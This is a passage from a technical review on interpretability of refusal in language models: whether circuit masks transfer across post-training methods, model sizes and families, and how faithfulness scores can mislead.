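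Trained masks are most useful for finding very small circuits, the size at which transfer was least reliable. They might transfer even less well than circuits from gradient scores, because training adjusts the gates to one another as well as to the model. However, a trained mask may include backup components that become important in the next version. Owusu and colleagues did not test either possibility.

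### Refusal after different kinds of safety training

Base models already show anchoring and entity tracking, but refusal comes largely from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chat model. A developer can repeat post-training without training a new base model, and two releases that share a base differ only in post-training.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared refusal with other things a model learns. To find where models store facts, they patched activations from true statements into false ones, such as from "The city of Paris is in France" into "The city of Seattle is in France". They mapped the layers and token positions where patching changed the model's true-or-false answer. Across seven datasets, the maps for the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher. The comparison leaves out weaker effects because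 the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero.

The direction that separates true from false statements also stayed much the same, and the base model's direction worked in the chat model. The chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect in the chat model. Post-training evidently changed how the model represents refusal, though it barely changed how the model stores facts.

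The form of post-training matters too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and taught each one to refuse in three ways:

- plain fine-tuning on example answers
- fine-tuning on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe
- preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers

In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and preference training were more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

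The components also changed. In Llama, the strongest effect after plain fine-tuning came from an attention head that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from an MLP block that promoted refusal, and after preference training the effects were spread over several MLP blocks. In Gemma, plain fine-tuning and preference training spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, while training with reasoning concentrated it in a few MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks dominated after every training method, but one that strongly suppressed refusal appeared only after training with reasoning.

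A mask fitted after one kind of training could therefore miss the main components after another, even though the two models have the same base and architecture. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* did not test this by moving a circuit from one model to another, and some of the differences may have other causes:

- Preference training used 11,179 prompts, while the other methods used 20,000. The comparison between plain fine-tuning and training with reasoning is better matched, and it also shows the clearer difference.
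- The models did not refuse equally often. On one set of harmful prompts, attack success for Llama was 34.3 per cent after plain fine-tuning, 6.7 per cent after training with reasoning and 1.2 per cent after preference training.
- The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so it is unclear how much two models trained by the same method would differ.
- In Gemma, the ranking of components depended heavily on the prompts. When the researchers resampled them, the average rank correlation was only 0.45 after plain fine-tuning and 0.39 after preference training.

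These results are compatible with Anthropic's case study. Post-training could produce refusal by combining functions that neurons already have, and different methods could combine different neurons. The chat model's refusal direction also works in the base model, which suggests that the base model already has much of what it needs to write a refusal.

A refusal mask is therefore most likely to keep working after an update that adds a little more training of the same kind, and least likely to keep working after the developer redoes post-training with a different method. This is an inference from these studies of circuits, neurons and directions, none of which trained a refusal mask on one release and tested it on the next.

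### A check before reuse

A researcher can find out whether an old mask still works by repeating the tests of sufficiency and necessity on the new version. This requires no training:

1. Run the new version without a mask and count written refusals of harmful requests and of matched harmless ones.
2. Leave only the circuit on and count again. If the circuit is still sufficient, it should refuse about as many harmful and harmless requests as the full model.
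3. Switch off the circuit, leave everything else on and count again. If the circuit is still necessary, refusals of harmful requests should fall sharply while the model still writes sensible answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several random masks that keep the same number of components in each layer.

If closed gates pass on average or counterfactual activations, the researcher has to recompute these on the new version. Activations from the old version could disturb the new model and make a good mask score poorly.

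With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and five random masks, the check covers 13 settings and requires generating 2,600 answers. A researcher could first measure only the logit gap between a refusing first word and a complying one, which takes one forward pass per request, and stop there if the mask does no better than the random ones.

Without the random masks for comparison, general damage like that *SafeEvo* reports in Qwen could look like proof that the old mask still locates the right components.

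Random masks may be too weak a control when the gates are on whole heads or blocks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of these large components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions, whereas circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. An old mask over heads could therefore do better than a random one just because it includes heads the model uses for almost everything. A mask of the same size trained on another behaviour would be a better control here.

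Small changes in the refusal rate mean little. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* reports that 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of one of its Gemma models with the same settings. Running the unmasked model twice would show a researcher roughly how large a difference to ignore.

The tests for sufficiency and necessity can give different results, which helps show what the new training changed. If the circuit is still sufficient but no longer necessary, the training has probably added another way to refuse. If it is still necessary but no longer sufficient, refusal now also depends on components outside the mask. If it is neither, the mask is of little use on the new version.

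Training a second mask on the new version and comparing it with the old one would be a poor substitute for this check. Separate runs on the same model already give quite different masks, so low overlap between versions would not show that the model had changed. In the anchoring study, even circuits that shared almost two thirds of their connections differed widely in faithfulness.

If the old mask only partly passes, a researcher may not have to start from scratch. If the trained gate values rank the components, lowering the cut-off would bring back some that were left out but have become more important. A shorter training run on the new version could also start from the old values, much as Mondorf and colleagues started Edge Pruning from gradient scores.

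## Reusing masks on a different model

Two separately trained models have no matching components, unlike a model and its fine-tuned version. This is true even when the same company builds both, so a mask trained on one must be translated in some way before it can be used on the other. *SafeSeek* reports "cross-model" generalisability, but it trained new masks on Qwen3-8B with the method it had used on Llama, rather than reusing the Llama masks.

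### Why the gates don't line up

The simplest obstacle is that models have different numbers of components. Llama-3 1B has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, and Llama-3 3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each. Counting heads and MLP blocks, the smaller model has 528 components and the larger one has 700. A gate for head 30 in layer 5 of the smaller model has no counterpart in the larger one, and the last 12 layers of the larger model would get no gates.

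Having the same number of heads would not be enough to copy a mask from one model to another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum is the same in any order. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states formally that if two heads in a layer exchange all their weights, the layer's output does not change. Within a head, multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix also has no effect if the key weights undo the change, so the individual numbers in a query have no fixed meaning either. A mask over those numbers would be as hard to copy as a mask over heads.

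Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, give an example with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same residual stream width, so a probe trained on one will run on the other, but it performs no better than guessing.

If two networks have the same shape, a researcher can try to match their parts and rearrange one network's mask to fit the other. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, did this for image classifiers, using masks that keep a tenth of the weights. They trained two networks from different random weights, ran both on the same images, and paired the units in each layer so that their activations were as strongly correlated as possible. They then reordered the first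 network's mask to match the second network and trained the second network again, holding the weights the mask removes at zero.

On a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mask gave 91.2 per cent accuracy in the network it came from, 88.7 per cent when copied unchanged to the other network, and 89.4 per cent when reordered. Reordering recovered a little over a quarter of the loss. With a harder set of 100 classes and a wider network, it recovered a third. The pairing was only approximate, but Adnan and colleagues found that it improved as networks got wider.

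Even the copied mask did fairly well, but this was an easier test than moving a refusal mask, because the second network trained under the mask and its weights could adapt to the remaining connections. A refusal mask goes on a finished model with fixed weights, where a misplaced gate switches off the wrong head. One-to-one pairing is also impossible between models of different sizes.

### Translating a circuit into a larger model

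*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (April 2026) drops the requirement that each component have a single counterpart. Its method, DFA, learns how much each component of a small source model should count towards each component of a larger target model. It works in five steps:

1. Compute an attribution score for every head and MLP block in the source model. This gives a list of scores, s.
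2. Multiply the list by a matrix of trainable numbers, W, which has a row for every source component and a column for every target component. The result, ŝ = sW, contains one score for every target component.
3. Pass each score through a sigmoid to get a gate between 0 and 1.
4. Run the target model with these gates, using activations from a counterfactual prompt as the replacement values.
5. Compare the result with the target model's normal output on the original prompt, and adjust W to reduce the loss.

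The loss is the KL divergence between the two outputs plus λ times the average gate. The second term penalises open gates, much as Edge Pruning does, but training changes W rather than the gates themselves.

For example, suppose the source model has two components with scores 2 and 0.5, the target has three components, and the rows of W are (1.5, −2, 0) and (0, 2, −4). The projected scores are 2 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 3 for the first target component, 2 × (−2) + 0.5 × 2 = −3 for the second, and 2 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2 for the third. The sigmoid turns these into gates of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.12, so the target's circuit consists mainly of its first component.

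For the two Llama models, W contains 528 × 700 = 369,600 numbers. Once W is trained, the researcher needs only the source model's scores to predict a circuit for a new task in the target model. The researcher ranks the target's components by their projected scores and keeps as many from the top as required.

With a matrix this large, a good result on a task used in training says little about translation. For a single list of source scores, some W exists that will produce any set of gates whatever, so training on one task amounts to training a mask on the target model by a roundabout route. The real test is a task that W has not seen. With plain gradient descent, the projected scores for a new task are

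ŝ = s·W₀ + Σᵢ (s · sᵢ) gᵢ

where W₀ is the matrix before training, sᵢ is the list of source scores for training task i, and gᵢ is the total correction that training on that task made to the target's scores. The product s · sᵢ is large when the two tasks use similar components in the source model. The prediction is therefore mostly a mixture of what W learned from the training tasks, with the most similar tasks counting most. If refusal depended on heads that none of the training tasks used, DFA would be unlikely to find them.

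### What the translation recovered

The researchers tested DFA on six tasks from Mueller and colleagues' benchmark: name completion, multiple-choice questions, addition, subtraction, and easy and hard school science questions. They scored circuits by CPR, the area under the faithfulness curve. An untrained W scored 0.25 on every task, the same as a circuit that restores nothing until every component is on. The faithfulness of such a circuit rises from 0 to 1 between the two largest sizes, 50 and 100 per cent, so the area under its curve is a triangle of width 0.5 and height 1.

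The table shows the results for transfer from Llama-3 1B to 3B, with integrated gradients as the attribution method. "Direct" means the researchers computed attribution scores on the 3B model itself. For an unseen task, they trained W on the other five tasks.

| Task | Direct | DFA, unseen task | DFA, same task | DFA, shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
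| Multiple choice | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Science, easy | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Science, hard | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

On average, the translated circuits for unseen tasks beat direct attribution, but only because of arithmetic, where direct attribution was no better than an untrained W. On the other four tasks, direct attribution averaged 0.44 and DFA 0.41. Direct attribution is a weak baseline at this size, since its score of 0.38 is not far above 0.25.

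Most of the "unseen" test tasks also had close relatives in training. When addition was the test task, subtraction was among the training tasks. When one set of science questions was the test task, the other was used in training, and the multiple-choice task resembles both sets. DFA scored 0.31 on name completion, the only test task with no close relative in training. Refusal would have no close relative in training either.

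As controls, the researchers shuffled the source scores before multiplying them by the trained matrix W, which lowered the average to 0.30, and shuffled the columns of W, which lowered it to 0.27. They also tried to copy the circuit as directly as possible by sending each source layer's scores to the target layers at the same relative depth. This scored 0.25 on every task, so depth and component type alone are not enough to locate a circuit in the larger model.

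These controls show that W depends on receiving the scores it was trained with, but not that those scores describe a circuit. Shuffling would also hurt performance if the scores only identified the task. A stronger control would be to shuffle the scores before training, giving each task its own shuffled order and keeping it throughout. If DFA still did well on unseen tasks, the source circuit could not be the reason.

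Translated circuits can beat direct ones, perhaps because DFA trains W by intervening in the target model, which lets it find combinations that gradient scores miss. When the researchers instead trained W to reproduce the 3B model's attribution scores, the average for unseen tasks fell from 0.44 to 0.31. The researchers' own explanation, that attribution gives a cleaner signal in small models, is less likely. In their reverse experiment, from 3B to 1B, direct attribution on the 1B model averaged only 0.31, lower than on the 3B model.

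Replacing W with a small neural network raised the average on tasks used in training from 0.38 to 0.50 but lowered it on unseen tasks to 0.32. The more flexible translator evidently overfitted the training tasks.

### Larger gaps and another family

Transfer was weaker between other pairs of models. The next table gives the multiple-choice results, again with integrated gradients. The paper reports recovery as DFA's score divided by the direct score, which counts the roughly 0.25 that an untrained W already gets as recovery. The last column subtracts the untrained score from both before dividing. For Llama 1B to 8B, this gives (0.51 − 0.25) / (1.02 − 0.25) = 34 per cent.

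| Models | Untrained W | DFA, best setting | Direct | Recovery as reported | Recovery above untrained W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

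Full recovery occurred only where direct attribution performed poorly. DFA scored about the same on the 3B and 8B Llama models, but direct attribution did more than twice as well on the 8B model as on the 3B.

Even these figures overstate how well DFA works, because each is the best result from up to three settings: training on the same task, on a related one, or on all the others. For Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B, DFA scored 0.25 on multiple choice when it hadn't been trained on that task, so it recovered nothing.

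The appendix results for Qwen contradict the abstract's claim that DFA consistently outperforms simple baselines. On multiple choice, at least one of the shuffled controls beat DFA's best setting for all three Qwen pairs with each of three attribution methods, so the learned correspondence didn't help in these cases. With basic attribution patching from 0.5B to 3B, for example, shuffled scores gave 0.57 and DFA gave 0.37.

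The circuit that researchers understand best, the one for name completion, also failed to transfer. Direct attribution scored 1.42 in GPT-2 medium and 1.30 in GPT-2 large, so both models have a circuit that the method can find. Translating the circuit from a smaller GPT-2 model scored only 0.22 to 0.30, even though all the models in this family share the same design.

The researchers did not test refusal, and all six of their tasks have short, fixed answers. They also did not move circuits between model families, such as from Llama to Qwen, so their evidence covers only different sizes of related models.

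The design would also need to change for the masks that have worked best on refusal. DFA covers only whole heads and MLP blocks, but SafeSeek did much better with gates on neurons than with gates on heads alone. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so a full matrix between the neurons of two models that size would contain about 210 billion numbers, about 26 times the model's parameter count.

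### A trained policy for pruning

Another option is to train a system to find circuits, then apply it to new cases without further training. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a higher reward. The program's policy, its rule for choosing actions, prunes connections from GPT-2 small.

For each behaviour, integrated gradients first selects 3,000 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections. At each step, the policy can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, remove all those leaving one component, or stop. After each cut, the model runs once to measure the circuit's faithfulness, f, which here is 1 minus the circuit's KL divergence as a fraction of the divergence with every connection cut. The reward for a step is the change in

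Φ = w(1 − k/3,000) − λ · max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of connections left, τ is the target faithfulness, and w and λ set the weight of the two terms. With a large λ, the policy gains by removing connections as long as f stays above τ, and loses heavily once it falls below.

Khadka trained one policy on 12 behaviours: four versions each of name completion, predicting a later end year for a war, and completing the documentation of a Python function. The frozen policy then pruned circuits for seven other behaviours, including acronyms, simple logic puzzles and capital cities. These circuits had 480 to 1,175 connections, and faithfulness ranged from 0.83 to 0.997 for the five behaviours with a reported score.

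The policy had learned something general about pruning. Khadka trained it further on one new behaviour for 80 rounds and compared it with a policy trained from scratch on the same behaviour for 200 rounds. The policy trained from scratch produced circuits that were typically 1.65 times as large. But ACDC, which starts afresh every time, found smaller circuits than the reused policy on nine of ten behaviours.

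Khadka trained and tested the policy only on GPT-2 small, and calls larger models "a separate challenge" because they have far more connections to choose from. The policy could be tested on another model, because it scores each connection from general properties, such as its attribution score, the layers it joins and the types of component at either end, and so could process a graph of any size. Nobody knows whether rules learned on GPT-2 small would work on a chat model. The policy would also need attribution scores from the new model to choose its 3,000 candidates, so it could not select a backup component that those scores missed.

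### Moving a reading of the activations

Bakker and Louizos had more success in October 2026 with a different kind of transfer, reusing probes that predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether a safety classifier will flag its answer. A raw probe fails on a new model because the two models use different coordinates for their activations. They therefore describe each activation by its angles to the activations for a fixed set of example texts, called anchors.

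Suppose one model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new text as (1, 1). Another model rotates this arrangement by 90 degrees, so the anchors are (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the new text is (−1, 1). The coordinates differ, but in both models the new text is at 45 degrees to each anchor. A probe that uses only these angles gives the same result for both.

In the main version of the method, the researchers join the activations from all layers into one long list before measuring angles. This gives one angle per anchor, so models with different numbers of layers produce lists of angles of the same length. To use the probe on a new model, the researchers only need to run the anchors through that model, with no labelled examples or further training.

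The results are in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. For flagged answers to the BeaverTails prompts, a probe trained and tested on the same model scored 94.9 per cent and a transferred probe scored 86.4. On the Toxic-chat prompts, the scores were 87.5 and 83.6. Averaged over the two sets, transferred probes kept 85 per cent of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On general-knowledge questions, a probe transferred from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion scored 94.8, compared with 96.0 for a probe trained on the larger model.

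These tests mostly used models from the same small pool. On three newer models from outside it, scores for flagged answers were between 57.5 and 79.2 on BeaverTails and between 66.9 and 87.6 on Toxic-chat. The BeaverTails figures are imprecise because the newer models gave very few unsafe answers. Transfer failed more clearly for a probe that predicts whether a mathematics solution will turn out correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, the transferred probe scored 52.4, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached about 78.5, so the information was present in its activations.

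Portable probes don't solve the problem of moving a mask. A probe can predict that an answer will be unsafe without showing which components produced it, and joining all the layers discards the depth at which the signal appears. The information a probe uses may also have no effect on the answer. The results do suggest that different models arrange their representations of the same texts in similar ways, even when their components don't correspond.

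That similarity might help match components between models. A researcher could run two models on the same prompts, describe each head by how its output differs from prompt to prompt, and pair heads across the models that have similar descriptions. This would extend the pairing that Adnan and colleagues used for image networks. None of these papers tests this on a circuit in a language model.

### When reuse pays

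A translation takes work to prepare, so it saves computation only if it serves enough behaviours. Let T be the one-off cost of preparing it, D the cost of analysing one behaviour directly on the new model, and R the cost per behaviour when using the translation. Reuse pays once the number of behaviours, N, satisfies

N > T / (D − R)

If R is at least as large as D, reuse never pays.

The DFA paper reports no running times, but its training sets allow a rough estimate of the compute. The six tasks together have about 65,000 training examples. For each example, the target model runs on both prompts and does one backward pass. If that counts as one unit of compute, one pass through the data takes about 65,000 units. Integrated gradients with five points takes about five units per example, so analysing a behaviour directly on the target model with 1,000 examples takes about 5,000. DFA still needs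 scores from the source model, which take about 1,700 units because that model is about a third of the size.

The *MechRL* paper reports that training the policy took about 600,000 forward passes and each use took about 2,500, while ACDC averaged about 6,600 on the seven new behaviours.

| Method | T | D | R | Behaviours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA, compared with integrated gradients | 65,000 | 5,000 | 1,700 | About 20 |
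| *MechRL*, compared with ACDC | 600,000 | 6,600 | 2,500 | About 145 |
| *MechRL* with extra training per behaviour | 600,000 | 6,600 | 42,500 | Never |

The number of behaviours DFA needs to break even with direct analysis depends heavily on the assumptions. Using 100 examples per behaviour instead of 1,000 would be closer to many refusal studies, and would reduce the compute for direct analysis so much that DFA would need about 200 behaviours. More than one pass through the training data would raise the number further, while a smaller training set would lower it. A larger target model increases the compute for direct analysis but also for training W, which limits the benefit to DFA. Even if analysing the source model took no compute, DFA would need 13 behaviours.

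Translation compares better with mask training than with gradient scores, because mask training takes more compute per behaviour. SafeSeek's training takes about 10,000 units. Nobody has tested DFA on trained masks, but if it could translate them as well as attribution scores, and training a mask on the source model took a third as much compute as on the new one, translation would start to save compute at about 10 behaviours.

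All these figures assume that the translated circuit is as good as the direct one, but for most pairs of models it was much worse. The figures also cover only computation. The work of collecting and labelling examples can matter more, so portable probes may save effort overall from the first use. Moving a probe to another model takes a single run over 300 or 600 unlabelled anchors and avoids labelling a new set of answers.

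Training a mask directly on the new model is less work than any of these translations for a team that wants only one refusal mask there. A translation makes more sense for a team that plans to map dozens of behaviours in the same model. Each W fits a single pair of models, so if the developer replaces the target with a newly trained model, the team needs a new W and again needs enough behaviours to justify fitting it. If the developer only fine-tunes the target, the columns of W still refer to the same components, and W might keep working for as long as a copied mask would.

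## What a faithfulness score leaves out

Researchers usually judge a mask, new or reused, by its faithfulness score. A circuit with a perfect score may still omit components that the model relies on, and a very different circuit may score just as well.

### Redundant components

In the earlier example, a model has two heads, A and B, either of which can trigger a refusal by itself. On a harmful request, the logit gap between a refusing first word and a complying one is 5 if at least one head is on and −3 if both are off. Training adds a penalty of 0.01 for each open gate.

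| Heads on | Logit gap | Faithfulness | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| A only | 5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| B only | 5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Neither | −3 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who ablates the heads one at a time would discard both, whereas mask training keeps only one, say A. The mask is perfectly faithful and as small as possible, but removing A from the full model doesn't weaken the refusal, because B still triggers it. Another training run might keep B, which would give two masks with perfect scores and no components in common. The six heads that researchers found by patching Llama-2 were similar in that they could produce a refusal, but the model still refused without them.

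*All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports redundancy in GPT-2 small's name completion. Removing any one of three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, but removing any two lowered it below 32 per cent. The three connections form a chain that a single cut breaks, so other routes must be able to take over after one cut but not after two.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the ways in which connections combine at the component that receives them. They call these combinations logic gates, which are unrelated to the gates in a mask:

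- At an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all the incoming connections carry the signal.
- At an OR gate, one connection is enough.
- At an ADDER gate, each connection adds its own share.

A search can start from the original run and replace activations with counterfactual ones, as Edge Pruning does. Replacing the activation on any one connection into an AND gate switches the gate off, so every connection looks important, but replacing one into an OR gate has no effect. A search can also start from the counterfactual run and restore original activations. Restoring one connection then switches on an OR gate but has no effect on an AND gate.

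The table applies Chen and colleagues' analysis to logic gates with two incoming connections. It shows how many of the two each method finds.

| Method | AND, from original run | OR, from original run | AND, from counterfactual run | OR, from counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Trained mask | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Attribution patching, ACDC and mask training all find both connections into an ADDER gate from either run. Attribution patching can miss a redundant pair of connections entirely because it scores each one with the other still in place. ACDC and mask training keep one of the pair. Which one they keep depends on the search order in ACDC and on the mask's starting values in Edge Pruning.

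A circuit needs only one connection from each OR gate to be perfectly faithful, so the faithfulness score cannot reveal that the others are missing. Chen and colleagues therefore train on both runs at once. For refusal, this would mean two tests of the same mask:

1. The circuit keeps its activations from the harmful request, and everything else takes its activations from the harmless one. The model should refuse.
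2. The circuit takes its activations from the harmless request, and everything else keeps its activations from the harmful one. The model should comply.

If the mask contains only head A, head B still carries the harmful signal in the second test and triggers a refusal, so training has to add B to the circuit.

Chen and colleagues tried the combined search on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing these circuits hurt the model's performance more than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, though the two kinds were about equally faithful. The improvement was largest for attribution patching, which had missed the OR gates completely.

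Repeated runs also agreed more closely. For Edge Pruning circuits of 1,000 connections on name completion, two runs differed by about 90 fewer connections on average. Two circuits of that size can differ by up to 2,000 connections, so it is hard to tell from this reduction how much of the disagreement OR gates caused.

Chen and colleagues use the same comparison to help sort the connections. They label a connection AND if only the search from the original run finds it, OR if only the search from the counterfactual run finds it, and ADDER if both do. On name completion, the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as expected of backups. But this rule should mislabel some connections when the search uses a trained mask, because a search from the original run would then also find one connection of each OR pair and that connection would be labelled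 ADDER instead of OR.

DiscoGP addresses the same weakness with a penalty that applies when the model still works after the selected components are removed. Chen and colleagues object that searches such as ACDC can't use such a penalty, and that the penalty doesn't distinguish the three types of logic gate.

### What replaces the ablated parts

Wang and colleagues' hand-made circuit for name completion had a published faithfulness score of 87 per cent, meaning its logit difference between the two names was 87 per cent of the full model's. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods. Some gave scores above 100 per cent and others gave negative scores, which would mean that the circuit assigns a higher logit to the wrong name.

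Several choices moved the score:

- Ablating connections instead of whole components raised it substantially. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and kept the circuit's own only at the token positions it specifies, the median was well over 100 per cent, although this version best represents the original hypothesis.
- Replacing components with counterfactual activations instead of averages lowered it.
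- Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered it.
- Calculating the average activations from more prompts raised it.

A faithfulness score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging first gives 2 / 2.05, or 98 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average 538 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave much higher scores.

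An average can also hide large errors in both directions. On a few prompts, the hand-made circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues recommend checking both the average and the worst cases. An average far above 1 (100 per cent) is itself a warning. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one kind of garden-path sentence, which at first leads readers to the wrong interpretation. According to the paper, the score is this high probably because the circuit lacks many of the features that push towards that interpretation.

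The type of ablation can determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a toy transformer compiled to calculate the fraction of x's so far in its input. One of its connections carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit doesn't need this connection under counterfactual ablation, which replaces the information with an identical copy, but does need it under zero ablation, which destroys the information.

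The ACDC paper searched for circuits using counterfactual ablation but judged the results against the circuit required by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for both steps and put the mask's gates on connections, all three methods they tested, including a trained mask, recovered the circuit perfectly. The mask's poor performance on toy models in 2023 was therefore partly due to a flaw in the test.

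In response, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark tests every circuit with counterfactual ablation, while Seth and colleagues' toolkit compares scores under different ablations. Using the same ablation for every circuit makes methods comparable, but a circuit that scores well under that ablation may still fail under another.

### Which prompts define the behaviour

A circuit search averages over a set of prompts, on the assumption that the model handles them all the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when this assumption is false. They mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, then used integrated gradients to find one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each circuit in the table contains 5 per cent of the model's connections.

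| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well on each task as the circuit made for that task. But it was mostly a combination of the two: 28 per cent of its connections were in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, and 55 per cent were only in the boxes circuit. A refusal mask trained on weapons requests and incomplete questions could likewise do well on both without showing that the model handles them in the same way.

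Examples of a single task can also need different circuits. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, changing only the wording, subject or complexity. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models and counted a transfer as failed only when the loss of faithfulness exceeded the measurement noise. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

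Overlap was a poor guide to transfer. The median overlap was 54 per cent for pairs that transferred both ways, 55 per cent for pairs that transferred one way, and 45 per cent for pairs that didn't transfer at all.

Their remedy is to group the prompts before searching for circuits:

1. Score every connection separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, record the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score.
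3. Compress each record to 20 numbers and cluster prompts with similar records.
4. Find a separate circuit for each cluster.

When the dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. The method also separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits didn't transfer, placing 87 to 100 per cent of prompts in clusters dominated by one variant. However, the circuits clearly specialised by variant in only four of these pairs, and a random split produced a similar boundary in two. On the other pairs, clustering did not consistently do better than a random split. Rai and colleagues also had to choose the number of clusters within a task themselves, because their automatic rule produced too many. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about where the mechanism changes.

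Grouping changes only which prompts are chosen, so researchers could group prompts before training refusal masks. The resulting categories might differ from those people define, such as weapons and fraud.

How much the circuits for different prompts overlap depends on the size of the components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and listed the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. The list typically covered 88.6 per cent of a prompt's circuit when the components were heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9 per cent when they were neurons.

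Neuron circuits were far more specific to their task than circuits of heads and MLP blocks. Ablating a task's own neuron circuit reduced accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits, compared with 0.7 points for heads and MLP blocks. A mask over neurons may therefore isolate refusal better than one over heads, but may also miss many of the neurons that matter for a particular request.

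### Token positions

Most masks give each component one gate for the whole prompt, although the component may do different things at different tokens. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors that arise when a search adds up scores across positions:

- Opposite effects cancel. A connection that scores 100 at one token and −95 at another has a total of 5, so it looks unimportant.
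- Small effects accumulate. A connection that scores 6 at each of 20 tokens has a total of 120, so it outranks one that scores 100 at a single token.

On name completion in GPT-2 small, cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the connections ranked in the top 1 per cent, while using a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9 per cent. Cancellation also affects trained gates, because the gradient for a gate shared by all tokens is the sum of its effects at each token, so positive and negative effects can offset each other.

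Haklay and colleagues score each connection separately at each position, as well as the connections through which attention heads carry information between positions. The resulting circuits had similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer connections on a task where the model predicts an end year for a war that is later than its start year. Much of the reduction probably comes from no longer having to include a connection at every token to use it at one.

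Prompts of different lengths make this harder, since the fifth token may be a noun in one and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels. When it was also told which tokens most affected the studied model's output, its labels produced circuits about as faithful as those based on human labels.

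The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, which would be hard to arrange for a varied set of harmful requests. A mask would also need at least five times as many gates if there were five spans. But it could show whether a component acts where the harmful word appears or at the chat formatting after it, where the Llama-2 team found a refusal signal.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

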